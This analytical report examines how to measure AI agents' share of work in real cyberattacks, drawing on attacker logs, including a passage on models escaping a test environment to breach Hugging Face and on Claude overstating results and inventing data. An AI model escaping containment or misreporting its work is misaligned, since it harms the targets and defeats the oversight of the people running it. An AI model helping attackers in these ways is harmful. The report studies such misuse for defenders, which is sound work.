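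Measured times for hacking tasks are scarce. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, just over a third of the tasks have times measured from experts who attempted them, and the rest have only experts' estimates. The institute has few measured times for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar study, by the firm Lyptus Research, that relied on ten security professionals.

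The analyst also has to choose how to average the times. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the arithmetic mean is two and a half hours, while the geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 4, is two hours. METR (2026) uses the geometric mean and estimates that the arithmetic mean would raise its averages by about 25 percent. It also leaves out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they would if failures counted as evidence of difficulty.

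The effect of these errors depends on how much human work the analyst includes. Suppose Claude's part of the exploitation example would have taken a skilled person 16 hours, and the operator spent ten minutes. The AI's share is then 99 percent, and if the 16-hour estimate is three times too high, the true share is still 97 percent. But if people also spent 20 hours preparing the attack, the AI's share is 44 percent, and an error of up to threefold in either direction could put it anywhere between 21 and 70 percent. Readers would therefore learn more from a range of hours than from a percentage, because the range would show both the size of the AI's contribution and the uncertainty.

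Human-equivalent time still measures only labour. Choosing a victim may take a person one minute, and estimating that time more accurately wouldn't show how much the choice mattered.

### Which published shares can be compared?

Two shares are comparable if they use the same unit, cover the same part of an attack, use the same rule to credit steps to the AI or a human, and come from similar records. The best-known figures don't meet these conditions. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports the AI's 75 percent in the Mexican case as a share of the remote commands sent to government computers. Anthropic didn't disclose the unit for its figure of 80 to 90 percent in the 2025 campaign, so the lower number doesn't show that the attacker in the Mexican case did more by hand than the operators in that campaign.

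The AI's share of the listed actions is higher in Anthropic's exploitation example than in its database example, but this doesn't show that exploitation was more automated. Anthropic may have described the exploitation in more detail, and the AI's share by time covers the same range in both examples.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. Anthropic applied one rule throughout its study of coding sessions, so differences between groups of users are meaningful. A publisher could track attacks over time in the same way if it kept counting the same unit by the same rule and checked that new scaffolding hadn't started splitting the same work into more calls.

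Very high AI shares of an attack's actions are hard to compare, even when they are calculated the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. No operator had chosen the company as a target. If a person had chosen it and made four other decisions, the AI would still have taken 99.97 percent of the actions.

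Approval points are easier to compare when two accounts cover the same stage. In Anthropic's exploitation example, a person had to approve the exploit before Claude used it. The system that Google reported in November 2026 could run an exploit automatically after finding a possible weakness, according to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. Google's case therefore appears to have had one fewer approval point at that stage. The comparison doesn't extend to the whole operation, since Google also found signs that the operator was interested in particular kinds of French websites.

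## What do attackers' own logs show?

An agent's software usually saves each prompt, command and result, so attackers who use agents end up with detailed logs of their own work. Investigators who obtain these logs can count what the AI did instead of inferring it from speed or style. Gambit Security, a firm in Tel Aviv, published counts for several campaigns in 2026, using records from attackers' servers. Its numbers are better supported than Anthropic's estimate for the 2025 espionage campaign, but each covers only the work that passed through particular programs.

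### Nine Mexican government agencies

The attack on the Mexican agencies ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, and the attacker stole 195 million citizen records, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). Gambit's technical report of April 2026 attributes about 75 percent of the remote execution of commands on the agencies' computers to Claude Code. It also lists 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions.

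On average, each prompt led to about 4.9 commands, and each session had 32 prompts. In ordinary coding with Claude Code, an instruction leads to around ten actions, and a typical session has about four turns. The attacker therefore seems to have steered the agent more often than most programmers do. The comparison is rough, because an agent's actions also include reading and editing files, which a count of commands may omit. Averages can also hide long unattended runs, since the totals would be the same if 1,000 of the prompts had led to two commands each and the other 88 to about 38 each.

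The attacker probably typed some of the 25 percent of commands that didn't come from the AI, since Expert Insights describes a mixture of manual techniques and AI-assisted automation. Others may have come from scripts, which can issue hundreds of commands without a person or a model choosing each one, so the share typed by hand may be less than 25 percent.

The figure also leaves out the prompts, which were human work. If the 5,317 commands make up the 75 percent, there were about 7,090 remote commands in total, and about 1,770 of them did not come from Claude Code. The AI's share then depends on what else the analyst adds to that total.

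| Steps counted | AI steps | All steps | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's commands and the prompts | 5,317 | 6,405 | 83% |
| All remote commands | 5,317 | 7,090 | 75% |
| All remote commands and the prompts | 5,317 | 8,178 | 65% |
| All remote commands, the prompts and the AI's analysis reports | 7,914 | 10,775 | 73% |

The analysis reports in the last row came from a different company's model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the attacker used to produce 2,597 reports on 305 servers, or between eight and nine per server. The 75 percent excludes these reports because they were not remote commands. Even counting each report as one step would probably understate the work, because a person can type a command in seconds but might need half an hour to read through a server's data and describe it. At half an hour each, the reports would represent about 1,300 hours of human work, though few attackers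 would have done so much reading without AI.

The attacker also had more than 400 scripts prepared for the attack. Adding them to the last row as one step each would change the AI's share only slightly, to 74 percent if AI wrote them all and 71 percent if people did. But writing a script can take hours, so this small difference understates how much the division of labour depends on who wrote them. If Claude wrote a script and the attacker ran it by hand, counting who issued commands would attribute that step to the attacker.

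Only some later accounts kept Gambit's unit of measurement, the remote command. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* correctly applied the 75 percent to remote commands. Check Point wrote in a blog post that the attacker "ran the entire operation with commercial AI handling the exploitation work", which does not account for the other 25 percent of commands.

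Accounts also differ on how many people took part. Check Point and SC Media describe a single attacker, while Live Science refers to a small group. If a second person worked from another computer, the recovered logs could be missing that person's commands, in which case the AI's true share would be lower.

### The Aurora ransomware chats

Aurora (also written Aur0ra) is a Russian-speaking criminal group that encrypts victims' files and demands payment. One of its affiliates, who carries out attacks for a share of the ransom, left a home directory open to the internet. The security firm CloudSEK (2026) found that the directory contained stolen credentials, the encryption program, the affiliate's chats with the coding agent Cursor, and a shell history, which is a list of commands entered at a terminal.

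CloudSEK and Gambit both published their findings on 27 August 2026. *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) called the two analyses independent, but *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the firms had apparently used the same directory. Two teams that read the same records can catch each other's mistakes, but they can't identify work that was never recorded.

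OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* dates the 28 chat sessions Gambit had from 8 April to 21 May and links them to ten target organisations. CloudSEK's larger set of records runs until July and covers more than 20 compromised organisations. At 17 of these, the operator gained control of the network or could work directly on a machine. If Gambit's ten targets are all among CloudSEK's victims, the chats cover fewer than half of those victims. An AI that did 90 percent of the steps against ten victims and none against another ten would have done 45 percent of the steps overall, assuming each attack took the same number of steps.

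The AI may also have helped with more attacks than the 28 chats cover. CloudSEK found the operator planning attacks with Cursor "in the final weeks" of a record that continues long after Gambit's last session. Claims Journal (2026) noted that CloudSEK did not say how many victims the group had compromised with AI's help.

In the chats, the operator provided stolen credentials or an existing route into the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the operator sometimes gave the agent only a goal and sometimes named the exact tool to use. The security firm Sophos reached a similar conclusion from Cursor files it recovered in late August. According to Markovic, it found that agents moved through networks with little human input, while people broke in and deployed the ransomware.

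The operator also gave the agent standing rules, which VMUG's *Vibe Hacking* (2026) describes as an attempt to avoid setting off alerts. One such rule may affect hundreds of later commands, but an analyst who counts messages would record it as one human step, or as none if it sits in a settings file. The number of human messages can therefore fall while the amount of human direction stays the same.

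The agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations but did not always achieve its objectives, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Counting every command in its log would overstate how much useful work it did, because the count would include failed attempts.

### Was the operator 30 to 50 percent faster?

The estimate of Aurora's speed gain comes from an interview with Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, who told Reuters that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster". Sela's reason is that the agent lets the hackers skip work they would otherwise do manually, but Satter's August 2026 Reuters story gives no measurement or method. The estimate is best read as an expert's impression after studying the chats.

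It is also ambiguous. If the operator worked at 1.3 to 1.5 times the former speed, the time saved is

1 − 1 ÷ 1.3 = 23 percent, up to 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5 = 33 percent

A ten-hour job would then take 6.7 to 7.7 hours. If Sela meant that the job took 30 to 50 percent less time, it would take five to seven hours, and the operator would work 1.4 to 2 times as fast as before.

It is also unclear which part of an attack became faster. In CloudSEK's quickest case, the victim appeared on Aurora's leak site, where the group names the companies it has attacked, barely two weeks after the operator's recorded access. If the hands-on work took three of those 14 days and would have taken four and a half without the agent, the operator did that work 1.5 times as fast, but the whole attack went only about 1.1 times as fast.

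The chats can show how long a task took with the agent, but not how long the same operator would have needed without it. The directory allows a rough comparison because it holds dated records for victims both with and without chats. But the operator may have used the agent mainly in difficult networks, which would make it look slow, or only after learning the routine, which would make it look fast. Reuters read parts of the chats and could not determine how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

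### Hundreds of online retailers

The operator in a more recent campaign gave much less direction. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of retailers that began by July 2026 and were still going on in late September. Gambit reconstructed them from the attacker's staging server, a machine for storing tools and stolen data.

Three open-source programs did most of the work. Strix searched for weaknesses, Cairn carried out break-ins, and Hermes took the operator's instructions and coordinated the campaign. The operator typed 1,951 prompts in 260 Hermes sessions, about 7.5 per session, compared with 32 per session in the Mexican case. Many prompts were only a few words long, such as an instruction to read a report on a target's weaknesses and start.

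Even so, counting only the steps in Hermes would underestimate the AI's share, because the operator did the typing there and the count would miss most of the unattended work done by Cairn and Strix. Cairn needed only a target and an objective, and then ran for hours. Strix ran 146 times in late August, for a total of 633 hours within 195 hours of clock time, so on average more than three scans were running at once.

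The records are also incomplete. The operator launched 105 Cairn projects between 10 and 15 September, but 57 had been deleted before Gambit could analyse them. If those were mostly failures, the surviving 48 make the agents look more successful than they were. The effect on the AI's share depends on how often the operator stepped in during the deleted projects. If the operator spent hours trying to rescue failing attacks and then deleted them, much of the human work is missing from the record.

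Gambit also relied partly on the agents' own accounts of what they had achieved. This can be risky, since Claude falsely reported some successes in the GTG-1002 campaign. Sela's team checked a substantial part of the claims against stolen data on the server and card-stealing code on retailers' websites, and found them accurate. Where the team couldn't check a claim this way, it looked at the technical logs, such as a server's response to a command.

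### A credential theft in under six hours

Google has published the duration, but not the AI's share of the work, for the password theft that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. After breaking into an organisation's cloud account, the attacker used it to steal thousands of credentials belonging to others, planning, building and running the theft in under six hours. Help Net Security quotes Google's researchers as saying that the AI managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and changed the internet addresses it used "without manual intervention".

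A time has some advantages over a share because it doesn't change when an analyst splits one command into ten, and defenders can use it to see how quickly they would have had to react. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, predicted that criminals would favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

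But the result depends on when the six hours began. ITPro's opening sentence puts the break-in within them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) says the attacker broke in first and then assembled the system, and Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* also puts the break-in before the agents' deployment. These two articles also mention preconfigured playbooks, files containing the agents' instructions for each part of the campaign. If the attacker wrote or collected these before the six hours began, some of the planning also falls outside that period.

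We can't tell from the six hours of elapsed time how much work the operator did. The operator may have typed one prompt and left, or may have spent the whole time reading results and deciding what to attack next. Google's statement about manual intervention covers the scanning, repairs and address changes, but not necessarily every decision in the campaign. We also can't tell how much time the AI saved, because ordinary scripts can test thousands of machines in an afternoon and we don't know how long this campaign would have taken without AI.

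### What each kind of record misses

Any share calculated from a single type of record is likely to be wrong in a predictable direction, because each type captures some kinds of work better than others.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses | Likely error in the AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's session logs | Prompts, commands and results | Work that people did outside the agent | Too high |
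| The attacker's shell history | Commands entered at a terminal | Many of the agent's commands | Too low |
| An AI company's records | Requests to its own models and the responses | Human work elsewhere and other companies' models | Too high if people did the missing work, too low if other models did |
| The victim's systems | Commands that arrived, with times | Preparation, later analysis, and who or what chose each command | Either way |

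The shell history can understate the agent's share of the work. Bash, a common program for entering commands on Linux, normally saves only what someone enters in an interactive session, so commands that an agent runs in the background often don't appear. This may partly explain why the two main accounts of the Aurora operator differ. CloudSEK lists Cursor only as a planning tool and names conventional programs for the rest of the attack, whereas Gambit describes the agent working directly in victims' networks. An analyst could get a fuller count by combining the chats with the shell history for the same victims and dates, counting each command once.

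An AI company's records usually make the AI's share look too high, but in the retail campaign they could have made it look too low. The operator used an Anthropic model in Hermes. Strix ran on GLM 5.2 and later a DeepSeek model, and Cairn ran on another DeepSeek model, so Anthropic's records would have included most of the operator's prompts but little of the unattended work.

In some attacks, AI companies can count even less of the activity. The automated system that Google reported in November 2026 was connected to both leading commercial models and local ones, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). A local model runs on a machine the attacker controls, so its developer receives none of the requests.

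A rapid series of commands on a victim's system may come from an agent or from an ordinary script, so crediting all such commands to an agent overstates the AI's share. But investigators can learn little from victims' systems about what attackers do with the data afterwards. Investigators who had only the Mexican agencies' computers would probably have missed the 2,597 analysis reports, and therefore a large part of the AI's work.

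Logs from an attacker's server can also contain someone else's work. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a copy of Claude that attackers took from a software developer's machine in February 2026. Its session folders still held months of the developer's website design and other harmless projects, which the investigators noticed when they put the sessions in date order. If they had counted every command in the folders, they would have counted the developer's projects as attack steps carried out by the AI.

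Finally, the cases with the best records may not be typical. Gambit found the Aurora chats, and Google found the November system, because attackers had left servers exposed. More careful attackers might also use agents differently. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, experts got more than twice as many actions from each instruction as novices did. If the same is true of attackers, the most skilled groups could have higher AI shares than the groups whose logs investigators have studied.

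## What human work is left out?

Logs of an attack mostly cover the period when the agent was running. People do much of their work before or after that, or in programs that keep no record. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that people have kept "the decisions that matter most to them", including which targets to attack, which results to trust and how to make money from them. Such a decision may take a single step, so counting it would hardly change the AI's share. People may also spend weeks building the attack system, and that work may not appear in the count.

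### Choosing victims

An operator may spend days reading about possible targets and then type one name. In the Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, a person made each targeting decision and Claude ran the commands. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine or military drones.

Some criminals who scan the whole internet choose their victims only after breaking in. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operator who scanned millions of targets and broke into more than 900. An automated program did the break-ins and sent the operator a one-line message about each, with enough detail to judge what the access might be worth. The operator then went deeper into selected victims, mainly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. Reading 900 messages takes hours of human work that a log of commands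 doesn't record.

AI can help with these choices too. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) reports on a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in six organisations in June 2026. At one of them, the operator asked which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them. We can't tell from the log whether the operator relied on the ranking or already had a good idea of what to take.

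People also choose which attacks to take part in directly. The Chinese-speaking group that searched network equipment for flaws, GTG-10007, ran AI workflows against organisations around the world. According to Anthropic, its operators spent most of their time developing the system and using its output. They joined intrusions only against victims in China, after a workflow had found a way in or they had gained access through weak or stolen passwords. A single estimate of the AI's share of the work across the whole operation would average those intrusions with others that ran almost unattended.

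### Building the system and supplying it

The developers of the GTG-1002 system wrote software that connected Claude to existing tools, so that Claude could run commands on remote machines, control a web browser and confirm that an exploit had worked. Anthropic hasn't said how long this took. But in a later analysis of attackers' methods, it argued that this kind of software, known as scaffolding, will set the most dangerous groups apart. It gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, even though the group used about as many techniques as attackers it rated medium-risk. The share of tactical work therefore excludes the building of the scaffolding, which Anthropic considers the most distinctive part of the operation.

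This work continues after the attacks begin. In GTG-20006, the person mainly revised "skills", files with instructions for how Claude Code should carry out each workflow. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, recovered a similar file from a French-speaking criminal who was collecting passwords and keys. It required the agent to start at least three research agents before writing code for any new service, and to record every invalid key before discarding it. The agent's settings also let it run 121 kinds of command without asking. Like the Aurora operator's standing rules, such files can replace many later instructions that an analyst would have counted.

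Attackers also need access to a model. Google's researchers said the cost of premium models and computing power is one of the main barriers to using AI in attacks, according to Help Net Security. Some attackers avoid this cost by stealing API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to an AI company. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 built a scanner to find such keys and, Anthropic reports, used them to run the campaign for a month. The attacker whose logs included a software developer's harmless projects had stolen several copies of Claude Code and ran the copy with those logs on a stranger's server, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

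Other attackers buy their access to AI. Google has found underground shops that resell stolen AI accounts, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Thieves who know nothing about a particular attack may therefore have done some of the work that made it possible.

The passwords attackers use to first get in can also come from a separate operation. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Anthropic traced most of this operator's confirmed break-ins to that search and a similar one on the code-sharing site GitHub. Software did nearly all the searching, but someone had to build it and keep it running. A count that starts at the first login leaves out both that human work and the automated search.

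### Checking the AI's results

In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the attackers had to check every claimed result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A false finding can raise the AI's apparent share in two ways. The count includes the actions the agent wasted on it, as it does failed retries, and often omits the human work of discovering the mistake. Suppose an operator types one prompt and the agent takes 100 actions to produce ten passwords, ten actions for each. The AI did 100 of the 101 steps in the agent's log, or 99 percent. The operator then tries all ten passwords by hand in another program, and only four work. If we count only the 40 actions that led to working passwords,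 and add the operator's ten checks to the prompt, the AI's share falls to 40 of 51 steps, or 78 percent.

In each of Anthropic's two worked examples, the operator spent at most 20 minutes, which is enough time to read a summary but probably not to make such checks on everything Claude had reported. Either people did the checking elsewhere, or Claude and other software did part of it, or the attacks in the examples went unusually smoothly. If people did the checking elsewhere, the estimate of the AI's share of the time would be too high.

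Some claims take more human work to check than others. A program can test thousands of passwords, because each one either opens an account or doesn't. Help Net Security describes a credential thief whose scanner automatically tested keys against the services they belonged to and collected 2,975 valid ones in about seven weeks. Judging whether a document is secret or already public is harder to automate, because it requires knowledge of the victim.

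Some attackers use AI for the harder checks too. According to Anthropic, the activist who attacked European parties had agents vet findings from different AI models. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, had a workflow that retested each finding before it went into a report. These checks leave less work for people but add AI steps.

People still notice problems that the model misses. Cisco Talos recovered five sessions in which an operator had AI build and run a system for sending bulk email. The operator spotted implausible statistics, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, and told the AI to find out what was wrong. The AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. A count of actions would include the AI's work both in creating and in repairing each fault, but only one step for the operator's complaint.

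An unnoticed mistake can do an attacker more harm than lost time. At an Australian energy utility, Claude tried to change the settings of a firewall, the device that controls traffic into a network. Help Net Security reports that when its first attempts failed, Claude downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the result, after which the firewall became unreachable. These actions would count towards the AI's share of the attack, although they may have cut off the attacker as well as the victim.

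Defenders who use AI have to do the same checking, and their costs are easier to see. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month in which nine government organisations used AI models to look for weaknesses in their own software. Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 for each of the 407 findings the participants identified. That doesn't include the time departments then needed to validate the findings and decide which to fix first. If a specialist costing £40 an hour needed one hour per finding, the checking would have cost about £16,300, more than using the models did.

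Attackers' AI can also create checking work for defenders. After PHP's developers fixed two serious flaws in the programming language in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Security specialists had to examine each one, according to Help Net Security. No estimate of the AI's share of an attack includes this work, because defenders do it.

### After the theft

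An AI can estimate what stolen data is worth, but someone usually has to find a buyer or persuade the victim to pay. For the 14 breached companies, Claude wrote a report on each successful break-in that included a dollar estimate, and the attacker eventually got a list of ways to make money. Help Net Security notes that the logs contain no evidence that any of these ways worked. The attacker may have failed, or may have sold the data somewhere the agents' logs don't cover.

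More established criminals put considerable work into this stage. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched Android apps also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the victims' addresses. GTG-50020 took about 26 gigabytes from one company and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group spent on the demands or on looking for buyers. A count that ends when the data leaves the network would exclude that time, even if it came to weeks.

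Spies have to make sense of what they take. GTG-20006 stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, parts and suppliers. Anthropic doesn't say how the group divided this work between people and Claude.

Attackers may also hand the work to other people. In GTG-1002, Anthropic saw evidence that the operators gave other teams lasting access to victims' networks once the first intrusions had met their intelligence goals. Those teams might have stayed in the networks for months. Unless they used Claude, their work could not have affected the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

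### Spreading preparation over many targets

Including preparation can change the AI's share more than any of the other omissions, but the size of the change depends on how often the attackers reuse their system. Suppose people spend 400 hours building one. For each target, the AI then works for four hours and an operator for ten minutes. If we ignore the building time, the AI's share of the hours is 96 percent, however many targets there are. If we include it, the share is

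4*N* ÷ (4*N* + *N*/6 + 400)

where *N* is the number of targets.

| Targets | AI's hours | People's hours, including building | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 400 | 1% |
| 30 | 120 | 405 | 23% |
| 104 | 416 | 417 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 567 | 88% |

The 30 targets match the approximate number in GTG-1002, but the 400 hours are invented, so 23 percent is not an estimate for that campaign.

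The 96 percent figure is the most useful of these for a company that wants to know how closely a person is likely to be directing an intruder in its network, because the building was finished before the intruder arrived. It also suits someone estimating how many more victims the same group could attack next month, since each new target takes only ten minutes of human work. Counting the building time gives the AI's share of the whole campaign's labour, which is 23 percent for 30 targets. The 400 hours of building are more informative than any of the percentages for judging whether a new group could start a similar campaign.

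The AI's share of the labour can change after the attacks have taken place. If the attackers in the example reuse their system on another 970 targets, the AI's share of the campaign rises from 23 to 88 percent, even though the first 30 attacks have not changed. An analyst who calculates the share when an AI company bans the attackers' accounts is using a cut-off date that has little to do with how the attackers worked.

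The example also assumes that the system never needs repair. If people spend two hours per target fixing and adjusting it, the AI's share at 1,000 targets falls from 88 percent to 61 percent, and it can't exceed 65 percent however many targets the group attacks. The groups whose records investigators have seen had to make such repairs, though some had AI do much of the work.

### What the AI did beforehand

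Leaving out the AI's preparation can also understate its share of the work. In the example, suppose agents spent 400 hours writing and testing code while people spent their 400 hours on the design. Over 30 targets, the AI would then account for 520 of 925 hours, or 56 percent. An analyst who added only the people's preparation would get 23 percent, which is as one-sided as leaving out all preparation.

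In the Bissa operation, ordinary software, not an agent, carried out the break-ins. An analyst who credits every command to whatever issued it would put the AI's share of the 900 break-ins at zero. But The DFIR Report found that the operator had used Claude Code to understand the scanner's code, investigate why it missed some targets and review its test results. The operator's records don't show how many of the break-ins would have failed without that help.

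If an operator runs an exploit by hand, that step counts as human work even if AI developed the exploit in advance, as with a script that AI wrote. GTG-10007's agents, for example, wrote attack code for network equipment, tested it on laboratory copies and revised it until it worked. Anthropic reports that the finished exploits went into the operators' private collection.

AI also writes plans. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in early 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reports that AI models gave this attacker step-by-step methods with expected success rates, time estimates and an order of priority. A plan like this may determine what happens in hundreds of later steps, whoever carries them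 out. In the "vibe hacking" case of summer 2025, Anthropic described Claude as both a technical consultant and an active operator, and a count of commands would leave out the advice.

But we shouldn't credit the AI with everything it planned. The firewall attacker's notes record repeated failures, because the targeted services were already patched, the necessary connections were closed or the flaws didn't apply to the victims' systems. The attacker mostly succeeded only with the simplest automated methods. A 50-step plan is weak evidence of AI involvement if the attacker had to abandon it at the third step.

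### The authors of existing tools

Some of the work behind an AI-assisted attack is done beforehand by people who aren't involved in it, usually for legitimate purposes. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools that other people had written and published. Cisco Talos found that the French-speaking criminal's password-collecting system grew out of exploit code that researchers had made public. A fraction that divides an attack between "AI" and "human" leaves out these people's work.

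Attackers can now download the scaffolding as well. In November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI models to automate several stages of an intrusion. Attackers had used it since at least August, and the FBI said it let people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Anthropic found that GTG-50020 and the activist who attacked European parties also used public programs of this type, such as PentAGI.

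A downloaded system can greatly increase the AI's share without the AI doing any more work. If the attackers in the preparation example need only ten hours to set up a free program, instead of 400 to build their own, the AI's share over 30 targets rises from 23 to 89 percent, even though the AI still works for 120 hours. The share rises because the calculation leaves out the time the program's developers spent building it.

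An analyst could give the people who wrote the existing tools a share of the work, but it would be hard to calculate. A scanner may have taken thousands of hours to write and have served many users, most of them defenders, and nobody knows how much of that time to assign to one attack. It is more practical to list the tools beside the percentage and say what each one did. This would also help readers judge how much the attackers needed the model, which can't be judged from the hours alone.

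## Why can a large share go with little dependence on the model?

Dependence is how much worse an attack would have gone without the model. To estimate it, an analyst compares the actual attack with a hypothetical one in which the same people pursue the same goal without the model. If the attackers had a 60 percent chance of breaking in with the model and would have had a 20 percent chance without it, the model added 40 percentage points to their chance of success. The number of steps the AI took isn't part of the calculation.

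An attack can depend heavily on a model for its speed but hardly at all for its success, so the analyst has to say which result is being compared. Without the model, the attackers might have broken into the same company two weeks later, or into five companies instead of 30. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) includes timing in its definition of a cause of disease, which covers anything without which the disease would not have occurred at all or would have occurred only later.

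Estimates of dependence also vary with when the attackers lose the model. If an AI company bans a group's accounts in the middle of a break-in, the group may have to stop because it built everything around that model. With three months' warning, it could have written scripts or hired people. The effect of a sudden ban therefore measures how much disruption the company can cause. To estimate how much the group needed AI in the first place, we have to consider what it could have done with time to plan without the model, which will usually give a lower estimate of dependence.

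### From 90 percent of the steps to 90 percent dependence

A reader who learns that AI did 90 percent of the steps may conclude that the attack depended 90 percent on AI. The reasoning needs four premises:

1. The AI did 90 percent of the steps.
2. Every step contributed equally to the result.
3. Without the AI, nobody else and no other software would have done its steps.
4. Losing a given fraction of the steps means losing the same fraction of the result.

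If all four are true, the attackers would have achieved 90 percent less without the AI. Suppose an agent breaks into 27 companies while people break into three others, every break-in takes the same number of steps, and the people have no time for more. Without the agent, the number of victims would fall from 30 to three.

The steps of an attack rarely contribute equally, but choosing the victim and scanning one port can each count as a single step. Often someone or something else could have done the AI's work. If a script could have done all of it, the attack didn't depend on the AI, even if the AI did 90 percent of the steps.

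Losing a contributor can also reduce the result by more than that contributor's share of the work. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps, each of which needs the one before it, and the AI does nine. If nothing can replace the AI, the attackers lose the whole result without it, not 90 percent. The same is true of the person who does the tenth step. Mayoral-Vilches describes an example from legitimate security work, in which an AI system called XBOW topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that passes reports of software flaws to the companies affected. XBOW generated 1,060 findings, but the platform's policy on automated tools required its makers' security team to review the reports before submitting them. The reviewers may have done a small part of the work, but XBOW couldn't have earned its place under those rules without them.

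An attack depends on the model less than the model's share of steps suggests if something else could have done those steps, but it can depend on the model more if each step is needed for the next. A reader can't tell from the share alone which effect is larger.

### Four combinations of share and dependence

The share and the dependence can each be high or low. The numbers in this table are invented.

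| What the AI does | AI's share of steps | Chance of success with the model | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks machines for a known flaw | 495 of 500 (99%) | 60% | 58% |
| Writes one exploit | 1 of 100 (1%) | 60% | 0% |
| Carries out a break-in for a novice | 99 of 100 (99%) | 60% | 0% |
| Tidies up one script | 1 of 100 (1%) | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, an agent examines hundreds of machines one at a time. The operator could have left a free scanner running unattended instead. The agent adds two percentage points because it occasionally detects something that the scanner has no rule for. Mayoral-Vilches ranks the scanner Nmap and the exploit toolkit Metasploit at the second-lowest of six levels of autonomy, because they carry out commands but leave every decision to a person.

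The operator who needs one exploit can do the other 99 steps by hand, but those steps are useless without the exploit, which the operator can't write. The chance of success without the model is zero only if the operator has no other way to get the exploit. If someone sells one for $5,000, the operator can still break in without the model, and using it just saves them $5,000.

GTG-10007, whose agents wrote exploits for network equipment, may have carried out attacks of this kind, but we don't know whether the group's own programmers could have written the same code.

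In the examples of the novice and the tidied script, the AI's share happens to match the attacker's dependence on the model. If an expert gave the same instruction as the novice, the AI's share would still be 99 percent, but the expert might have had a 55 percent chance of success without the model. The novice depends on the agent because the novice lacks the skills to do the work alone, and counting the agent's steps can't measure that lack.

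### GTG-1002 and its familiar tools

Critics of Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign argued that the AI had added little because the attackers used well-known open-source tools. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," Kevin Beaumont told Ars Technica, which reported that many researchers compare AI's contribution to that of Metasploit and SEToolkit, a program for deceiving people into giving attackers access. Hackers have found both useful for decades, but neither greatly increased their capabilities or the severity of their attacks. Ars Technica added that defenders can easily detect the kind of tools GTG-1002 used, and that nothing suggested AI had made them more powerful or harder to detect.

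Anthropic had already acknowledged in its report that the tools were ordinary. It argued that attackers' capabilities increasingly come from "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation", that is, from coordinating many existing tools at once. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at Sophos, took a position between the two in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He said the attackers had apparently replaced the person who would normally operate the tools with an agent, and so moved through the attack much faster. Defenders therefore had less time to respond, though they faced nothing new.

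The critics are right that the use of known tools is evidence against a new ability. If a skilled person could have broken into a given company with the same scanner and password cracker, the attackers may not have needed AI for that company. But we still don't know how many companies they could have attacked without AI, or how quickly. Speed can also decide whether an attack succeeds. If a company takes three days to notice an intruder, an attack that takes one day may work where the same attack over ten days would fail.

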